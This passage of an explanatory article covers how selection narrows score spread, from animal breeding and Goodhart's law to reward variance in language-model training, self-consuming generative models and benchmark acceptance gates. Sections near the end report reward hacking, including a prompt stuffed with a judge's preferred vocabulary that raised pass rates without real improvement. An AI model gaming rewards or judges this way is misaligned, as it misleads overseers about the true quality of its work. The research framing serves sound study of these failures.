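In the running example, with the top 10% of both sexes as parents, the parents' breeding values have a variance of 0.58. Half of that is 0.29, and the random deviation adds 0.50, so the offspring have a variance of 0.79. The next generations have variances of 0.75 and 0.74, and there the decline nearly stops. Treating each generation as normally distributed, the gains compare with repeated cuts in a fixed pool as follows:

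| Round of 10% selection | Gain, fixed pool and same score | Gain, new generation each round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.24 | 1.24 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 1.04 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.42 | 0.99 |

After four rounds, only one in 10,000 of the fixed pool's candidates remains, with an average target of 2.80. The breeder has reached an average of 4.26 and still has a full generation to choose from.

Dekkers works through a stricter case, in which breeders keep the top 5% and the genetic variance starts at 100. The gains in successive generations are 14.6, 12.1, 11.6, 11.5 and 11.5, while the variance falls to 73. When the breeders stop selecting, the variance recovers to 87 in one generation and 93 in the next, because each generation of reproduction halves the remaining shortfall from 100.

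Breeders lose more of the gain when they select on a prediction from genetic markers than when they select on the trait itself. Van Grevenhof and colleagues put the long-run loss at 27% when 5% are selected, however accurate the prediction is, compared with 21% for selection on the trait at a heritability of one half. The markers predict only part of the breeding value, and all of the reduction in variance falls on that part. The variance of the predictions settles at 1/(2 − k) of its original level, where reproduction replaces as much variance as selection removes. With 5% selected, that level is 0.54. Gain is proportional to the square root of this variance, so 0.73 of the gain remains.

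This can reverse a comparison between two methods. At a heritability of 0.25, selecting on the trait and selecting on a marker prediction with an accuracy of 0.5 give the same gain in the first round. After a few generations, selecting on the trait gains 18% more per generation. Selecting on markers can still gain more per year, because breeders can test animals at birth instead of waiting for the trait to appear.

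In Bulmer's model, even the strictest selection reduces the gain per generation by no more than 29%, because 1/(2 − k) approaches one half as k approaches zero. *Singular effect of linkage on long term genetic gain* (2024) uses this extreme case as a simplification, selecting only gametes whose genetic value lies exactly at the threshold. The selected gametes have zero variance, but random recombination restores the variance to half its original level in one generation, and does so again after every later round.

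Genes that lie close together on a chromosome weaken this recovery because they tend to pass to offspring together. Bulmer found that the lasting reduction in variance depends on the harmonic mean of the recombination fractions, which measure how often reproduction separates each pair of genes. The fraction is one half for unlinked genes. The mean is probably not much lower in species with many chromosomes, but Bulmer thought it might be 0.1 or less in fruit flies. With a mean of 0.1, his formula implies that the gain in the running example would settle at 0.64 per generation instead of 0.98. This account fits experiments from the 1970s in which, according to *Emerging issues in genomic selection*, fruit flies responded less to long-term selection when researchers suppressed the crossing-over that separates linked genes.

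Farm data show a smaller loss than these examples. In *Selection and drift reduce genetic variation for milk yield*, Macedo, Christensen and Legarra (2020) found that females of a French dairy sheep breed had lost about 13% of their genetic variance. They attributed 10 percentage points to the Bulmer effect and 3 to drift, the loss that occurs in any limited population as its members become more closely related.

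The loss eventually becomes permanent, because real traits depend on a finite number of genes and selection changes their frequencies. In the simulations in *The long-term effects of genomic selection*, genetic variance fell by more than 20% in the first three generations, mostly through the Bulmer effect, and then kept falling. After 50 generations, less than a quarter of it was left under selection on marker predictions, compared with about 40% under selection on the trait itself.

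### Slower gains and Goodhart's law

In a fixed pool, the narrower spread of scores slows gains in the proxy and the target together. In the running example, the target still rises by half as much as the score. Diminishing returns are therefore not evidence that the proxy has become a worse measure of the target.

Breeding makes the proxy somewhat worse even without cheating, though the decline stops by itself. Each generation has fresh error of the original size but less variation in the target. In the running example, noise inflation rises from 2 to about 2.35, and the share of the parents' score advantage that their offspring inherit falls from 50% to about 43%.

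People can change their own scores, and developers can change a system's score by adjusting the system between rounds. This suggests a second way that narrowing could lead to the problem Goodhart's law describes. When the leading candidates' scores are close together, a small gain moves a candidate past many rivals, so any easy way to get that gain becomes attractive.

The arithmetic supports part of this. Suppose a random candidate can add 0.2 points to its score without improving the target. In the first 10% cut of the running example, the extra points raise its chance of acceptance from 10% to 12.7%. In a second 10% cut on the same score, they raise a random finalist's chance from 10% to 14.4%. If the second cut uses a new score with independent error, they raise it only to about 13.1%, because the finalists' new scores are more spread out.

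A real improvement of 0.2 points would raise the candidate's chance by exactly as much as gaming the score by 0.2 points. Crowding makes every point more valuable, whatever its source, so it favours gaming only if gaming takes less effort than improving. That is plausible among finalists who have already made the easy improvements, but the shape of the score distribution can't show which takes less effort.

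Evidence from actual contests is suggestive at best. The New York tutors sold advice on exploiting the scoring scale in a crowded contest, which fits the argument. But such advice would be worth buying under any cut-off, and Feinman's data don't show whether closer scores made it more popular. On the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, very small gains were often enough to take first place in 2025, but the figures from Xu and colleagues don't show how developers obtained them.

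Job applications on Freelancer.com provide evidence against the argument from crowding. Once an AI writing tool had narrowed the differences between workers, employers relied less on cover letters and more on reputations. A selector who responds like that reduces the reward for an extra point just as points become easier to get. The argument is therefore strongest where the selector can't or won't stop using the score, as with an admissions rule fixed in advance. A good test would follow one such contest as its scores drew closer together, with the prize unchanged, and measure whether candidates spent more on preparation that raises the score but not the target.

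## Reward spread in the training of language models

Developers often improve a language model by scoring its answers and making high-scoring answers more common. This score, called the *reward*, usually comes from a reward model trained on people's preferences when requests are open-ended, but for maths or programming it can come from an automatic pass-or-fail check. The reward is the proxy score U, and the target V is how good the answer really is. The effect of a narrow spread of rewards depends on how the developer uses the rewards.

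### Three ways to use a reward

In *best-of-n* selection, the model writes n candidate answers to a prompt and the system returns the one with the highest reward, without changing the model. Selection pressure rises with n. One measure of that pressure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which grows as the distribution of returned answers moves away from that of the model's ordinary answers. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, quotes an upper bound of ln n − (n − 1)/n on this divergence. For ten answers the bound is 1.40 nats, or 2.0 bits, compared with 3.3 bits for accepting the top tenth of a large pool.

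A developer can also generate many answers, keep those whose reward exceeds a threshold, and train the model to write more like them. A lower acceptance rate makes selection stronger in each round, and further rounds add to it.

*Reinforcement learning* adjusts the model directly in response to rewards. In a common version, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model writes a group of answers to one prompt, and each answer gets an *advantage*:

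advantage = (reward − group average)/group standard deviation

Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and answers with negative advantages less likely. There is no cutoff score for accepting answers, so the strength of selection depends on the size and number of the updates and on any penalty for moving away from the original model.

Best-of-n selection uses only the order of the rewards, so shrinking their range to a tenth without changing their order would not change which answers it returns. Reinforcement learning also uses the size of the differences between rewards, so a narrow spread can affect it directly.

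### Groups whose answers all score alike

If every answer in a group gets the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group teaches the model nothing. With pass–fail rewards this is common. Suppose each answer passes with probability q, independently of the others. All G answers in a group then score alike with probability

q^G + (1 − q)^G

For groups of eight, the chance that every answer gets the same reward is under 1% when the model passes half the time, 43% at a pass rate of 90%, and 92% at 99%. It is also 92% at a pass rate of 1%, because rewards are uniform whether all the answers pass or all fail.

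In language model training, the lack of spread in the reward is itself the problem. It arises partly because the reward has a ceiling, so right answers all score 1 even though they may differ in clarity.

*DAPO* (2025), which describes a training system based on group comparisons, notes that when a prompt's answers all pass or all fail, fewer prompts contribute to each update and the updates become noisier. Its dynamic sampling step discards such prompts and draws others until the batch is full. In its experiment, training reached the same performance sooner with this step than without it. According to *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026), dynamic sampling contributed more than any other change to DAPO's accuracy gain over GRPO.

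The remedy requires more prompts as the model improves. With groups of eight, filling one place in the batch takes about 1.8 prompts at a pass rate of 90% and 13 at 99%. *DAPO* argues that this need not slow training much, because a few very long answers usually take up most of the generation time.

*Reinforce-Ada* (2025) objects that discarding uniform groups concentrates training on prompts of middling difficulty, and proposes generating more answers to hard prompts. If the model answers a prompt correctly 1% of the time, eight answers have an 8% chance of including a right one, while 64 answers have a 47% chance. *Learning from Hard Prompts* instead increases the advantages of rare right answers.

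### Reward variance and the speed of learning

Rewards that differ only slightly still give a signal, but a weak one. A simplified form of training shows why. Suppose training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(sU) and rescales the probabilities to add up to 1, where s measures the selection pressure. This is also the exact solution to a common reinforcement learning objective, which maximises the average reward minus 1/s times the KL divergence from the original model. Differentiating the averages with respect to s gives

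dE[U]/ds = Var(U)

dE[V]/ds = Cov(U, V)

The average reward therefore rises at a rate equal to the variance of the reward. The covariance of reward and target can't exceed the product of their standard deviations, so a narrow spread of rewards also limits how fast the average target can rise or fall. If a model had learned to reproduce exactly the top tenth in the running example, a small further increase in s would raise both averages only 17% as much as the same increase would in the whole pool.

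Actual training adjusts a model's parameters, not each answer's probability separately. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove a related result for language models. The time needed to raise the average reward, or the average quality, by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

(reward variance)^(−1/3)

The theorem uses the variance of the reward across the model's answers to each prompt at the start of training, averaged over prompts. If this variance is a thousand times smaller, the minimum training time is ten times longer. High variance doesn't guarantee fast learning, because the theorem gives only a minimum.

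Razin and colleagues tested this by training a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, Pythia-2.8B. An existing reward model stood in for true quality. They trained five other reward models on its preferences, varying how many of the training examples came from Pythia's own answers. They also made a version of the true reward that kept every ranking but squeezed the scores together. After putting all the rewards on a common scale, they measured the variance for the starting model and the share of its answer pairs that each reward ranked correctly:

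| Reward | Variance | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Trained only on Pythia's answers | 0.630 | 66% |
| Trained half on Pythia's answers | 0.555 | 64% |
| Trained only on other models' answers | 0.314 | 59% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% |
| True reward, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% |

The reward whose scores were squeezed together raised true quality much more slowly than the less accurate rewards. During the first couple of passes through the training prompts, one of the imperfect rewards worked better than the true reward. With longer training, quality levelled off earlier under imperfect rewards and sometimes fell.

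After one pass, reward variance correlated at 0.98 with the increase in the training reward and at 0.83 with the increase in true quality. Ranking accuracy on Pythia's answers correlated at −0.28 with the increase in true quality. These figures come from only a few rewards, including one built to combine perfect accuracy with low variance, so the negative correlation is weak evidence about reward models in general. The average of variance and accuracy best predicted the increase in quality, with a correlation of 0.94.

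Independent error in the reward increases Var(U) but not Cov(U, V), so the reward rises faster while the target improves no faster. A second experiment by Razin and colleagues is consistent with this. The reward model with the highest variance for every starting model also produced the largest gain in its own reward, but it was inaccurate, and true quality did not rise correspondingly.

These experiments are good evidence that a narrow reward spread slows learning. The narrow spread in them came from the choice of reward model and starting model, not from selection.

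### Dividing by the group's standard deviation

GRPO's division offsets some of the slowdown by giving narrow groups as much weight as wide ones. For example, a group with rewards of 0.69, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.71 and a group with rewards of 0.1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9 both get advantages of −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41, so the model learns equally strongly from each. But if the reward model's scores for equally good answers typically differ by 0.02, the order in the first group could easily be an accident, while the order in the second is almost certainly meaningful.

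In the simplified model of training, dividing the rewards by their standard deviation changes the target's rate of improvement from Cov(U, V) to the correlation between U and V times the standard deviation of V. With this division, an update on the top tenth in the running example improves the target 41% as much as an update on the whole pool, instead of 17%. If the correlation is negative, the division speeds up damage to the target that a shrinking spread of rewards would otherwise slow.

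For pass–fail rewards, dividing by the group's standard deviation gives rare passes a large weight. If four of eight answers pass, each passing answer has an advantage of 1. If only one passes, its advantage is 2.65, the largest possible in a group of eight. This helps the model learn from hard prompts if the check is reliable.

Suppose, however, that the check passes 1% of wrong answers. If half the answers to a prompt are right, about 1% of the answers that pass are wrong, but if only 1% are right, about half of those that pass are wrong. The division therefore gives the most weight to the least reliable passes.

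Without the division, the advantages in the group with closely spaced rewards would be only −0.01 and 0.01. Errors in those rewards would do less harm, but real differences of the same size would also have little effect. Dividing instead by a single standard deviation calculated across many groups controls the overall size of the updates without magnifying the small differences within the narrowest groups.

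In their main experiments, Razin and colleagues used RLOO, which compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the other answers and doesn't divide by the standard deviation. They also ran experiments with GRPO, which does divide by it, but they did so to compare reward models, not to test the effect of that division.

### Models retrained on their own selected outputs

The clearest theoretical case of selection narrowing the spread of rewards comes from image generators. Midjourney, for example, offers four images for each request, and people pick a favourite, which ends up in datasets that later models train on. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens if this continues for many rounds.

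In their model, someone chooses among K outputs, and the chance of choosing each is proportional to W = e^U. The next model trains only on the chosen outputs. If W has a maximum W*, then its average in round t + 1 satisfies

Eₜ₊₁[W] ≥ Eₜ[W] + ((K − 1)/K) × Varₜ(W)/W*

The average reward can never exceed W*, so the sum of its increases is finite. The sum of the variances must then also be finite, so the variances shrink towards zero. Eventually almost all outputs have the highest reward that the first model could reach.

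Suppose half of a model's outputs have a reward of 0 and the other half a reward of 1. If people choose among very many candidates, each round multiplies the odds of a high-reward output by e. The share of high-reward outputs rises from 50% to 73%, 88% and 95% over three rounds, and the reward variance falls from 0.25 to 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05. With only two candidates per choice, the same change takes about twice as many rounds.

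The theorem relies on the reward having a maximum. With very many candidates, a round of selection multiplies probabilities by e^U. If the reward were normally distributed, and so had no maximum, each such round would raise its mean but leave its variance unchanged.

The theorem also assumes that each model exactly reproduces the distribution of the selected outputs. Under this assumption, retraining can only change how often the original outputs occur, as in repeated selection from a fixed pool. An actual model may generalise and produce new outputs, so retraining it is more like breeding a new generation from selected parents.

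Ferbach and colleagues tested the loop on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In each round, their model generated 50,000 images, and they used simulated choices to select 2,500 to keep. When the reward was a classifier's probability that the image showed an aeroplane, the outputs collapsed towards that class within ten rounds. When the reward was the classifier's highest probability for any class, some classes still grew at the expense of others. These tests tracked average rewards and class shares, so they support the theorem only indirectly.

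Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, tracked the reward variance itself in a simulation with two clusters of outputs. With a single reward, the variance collapsed, as the theorem predicts. When they switched at random between two rewards that favoured different clusters, both rewards kept a positive variance. If the most favoured points in the two clusters were less than about two units apart, the variance dropped sharply and the outputs gathered around a compromise between them.

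Falahati and colleagues used entropy to measure the variety of the images on CIFAR-10. The variety was equivalent to about one equally common class with a single reward, three with two equally frequent rewards, and more than five with five. Using one of two rewards only 30% of the time gave almost as little variety as never using it. A lasting spread in reward isn't necessarily a sign of quality here. Each reward keeps its variance because many outputs score poorly on it and suit the other reward instead.

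The variety of a language model's outputs and the spread of their rewards can also change separately. Gai, Zeng and colleagues prove that reinforcement learning tends to make a model's answers less varied (*Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*, 2025). The model could lose that variety among correct answers that already had the same reward.

### Adding data that nobody selected

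Mixing original data into every round of training can stop the reward variance from vanishing. If a share α of each round's data comes from a fixed reference source, and the model fits the mixture exactly, the variance can't fall below α times the reference source's variance. When Ferbach and colleagues trained on two parts real images to one part selected images, the classes stayed roughly balanced, while the average reward rose and then levelled off.

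They also prove that the model stays within a fixed KL divergence of the reference source if selected outputs make up less than 1/K of the training data, which is less than a quarter with four candidates per choice. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (Zhao, Fu and Pham, 2025) shows that staying below the same threshold guarantees a single stable end point, even when people's preferences vary.

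Zhao and colleagues find that, without reference data, a slight change in the reward can lead to a very different final model. Suppose two outputs start equally common and tie for the highest reward. If a scoring error adds 0.01 to one output's reward, that output will be about 150 times as common as the other after 500 rounds of selection among very many candidates. Repeated selection can therefore magnify a tiny error, much as dividing by a small standard deviation does.

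Reference data doesn't protect against every problem. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) reports that a limited amount of real data was not enough to counter malicious selection. Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, study two models that train on each other's outputs. Adding human-selected data to one model's training can lower the average reward of either model, because it changes the other model's outputs, which the first model then trains on. Both papers are about the direction of training, not the spread of rewards.

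*Reward hacking* means getting a high reward by exploiting a flaw in the reward instead of doing the task well. The theorem of Ferbach and colleagues does not rule out that the highest-reward outputs exploit such a flaw. Suppose one output in a thousand does, and gets a reward 1 higher than the others, which all get the same reward. With many candidates, the exploiting outputs make up 52% of the total after seven rounds and 99.9% after 14. The reward variance rises from 0.001 to 0.25 and then falls back to about 0.001. A developer who looked just for a narrow spread would notice the problem only after nearly all outputs exploited the flaw.

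### When more selection lowers true quality

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) established the standard experiment on optimizing a reward too strongly. They used one reward model as the "gold" standard of quality and trained proxy reward models on its preferences. As they selected more strongly on a proxy's score, that score kept rising, but the gold score eventually fell.

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, look for the number of answers at which best-of-n selection should stop. They convert each reward to a percentile u between 0 and 1. The highest of n percentiles has density nu^(n−1), so if v(u) is the average true quality of answers at percentile u, the expected quality of the winner is

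∫₀¹ v(u) nu^(n−1) du

They state that, as n grows, this quality can rise throughout, fall throughout, or change direction once. The point after which it declines is the *hacking threshold*.

The theorem is stated for any bounded true quality, but it does not hold for all of them. Suppose answers between the 50th and 90th percentiles of reward are right, the top 1% are also right, and all others are wrong. The chance that the winner is right is 41% for one answer, 63% for three, 29% for 25 and 95% for 300, so it changes direction twice. The claim holds if v(u) changes direction at most once. Otherwise, Khalaf and colleagues' method, which solves for a turning point, could give three answers as the best number when 300 would be much better.

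In one experiment, researchers generated 60,000 answers to a single prompt and made true quality fall as the reward rose among the top scorers. They compared best-of-n with soft best-of-n, a more cautious rule that chooses at random but gives higher-scoring answers a better chance. Even when reward and quality disagreed only in the top 5%, soft best-of-n achieved about 10% higher quality from around 50 answers onwards.

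In another experiment, small reward models trained on 10,000 to 80,000 preferences from a gold model, in some cases with 25% label noise, scored 12,600 answers per prompt. In some runs the gold score rose and then fell, and in others selecting on the small model's reward was harmful from the start. Choosing the best number of answers, or the right amount of randomness, requires gold scores for a sample of answers.

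These failures occur because the highest-ranked answers are not the best ones. Narrow spread can't explain them, since best-of-n depends only on the order of the rewards, not the distances between them. The narrowly spread but perfectly accurate reward that trained Pythia slowly would work perfectly for best-of-n.

Wahi uses mathematics and published results, without new language-model experiments, to compare reward hacking through changes to a model's parameters, selection among its answers and edits to its instructions. Wahi mainly concludes that the distance a model has moved from its starting point doesn't determine how much hacking occurs. A small shift can favour a flaw that the model can already exploit, while a large shift may be harmless if the reward is accurate throughout. In one case, an edited prompt contained the vocabulary that an AI judge preferred, and the share of explanations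 the judge passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system became no more precise at identifying defects. This is evidence that the proxy was exploited, but nothing indicates that a narrow spread contributed.

### Acceptance gates that reuse a benchmark

AI agents can also propose changes to an AI system, which an *acceptance gate* then filters. The proposed changes are the candidates, their benchmark scores are the proxy, and the current version's score sets the threshold. If the gate uses the same test questions in every round, some changes will pass because they happen to suit those questions.

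Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, measured how often this happens. A language model proposed up to eight changes per round to a program that classifies forest cover, for 200 rounds. The gate used 2,000 test examples throughout, and the researchers checked accepted changes on 50,000 separate examples. They called an acceptance false if the change brought no improvement on the separate examples. The results for three of the eight gates, over 30 runs, were:

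| Gate | Acceptances per run | False acceptances in all runs | Final improvement (percentage points) | Overstatement (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the highest scorer if it beats the current version | 13.0 | 75 | 7.04 | 0.43 |
| Strict test, same standard every round | 1.3 | 0 | 2.35 | 0.21 |
| REUSE | 3.2 | 0 | 7.02 | 0.05 |

About 19% of the changes accepted by the simplest gate were false, and the worst gate's rate was 20.7%. Some of these changes may have been tiny real improvements, since even 50,000 examples leave some uncertainty. With 10,000 test examples instead of 2,000, the simplest gate still falsely accepted 71 changes, but its overstatement fell to 0.15 points.

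Sun and colleagues' gate, REUSE, shows the proposing model only whether a change was accepted, not its score. It also divides a fixed allowance for error among all the sequences of decisions that could have led to each comparison. With an overall allowance of 0.05, each comparison in the first round gets about 0.0016, or 50 times as much as under the strict test. By round 100, after three acceptances, each gets about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶. The gate can therefore accept large early improvements but requires extremely strong evidence for later ones.

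The simplest gate finished with as large an improvement as REUSE, so the false acceptances did little lasting damage in this experiment. But REUSE's accepted changes and reported gains were more trustworthy, which matters more when a bad change does serious harm or is hard to reverse.

The overstatement comes from selection, as it does on leaderboards, and gets worse when later proposals adapt to earlier results. Crowding could add to it if late proposals differ less from the current version, because chance would then decide more of the comparisons. Testing this would require tracking the spread of the candidates' true improvements and the error in the changes the gate accepts from round to round.
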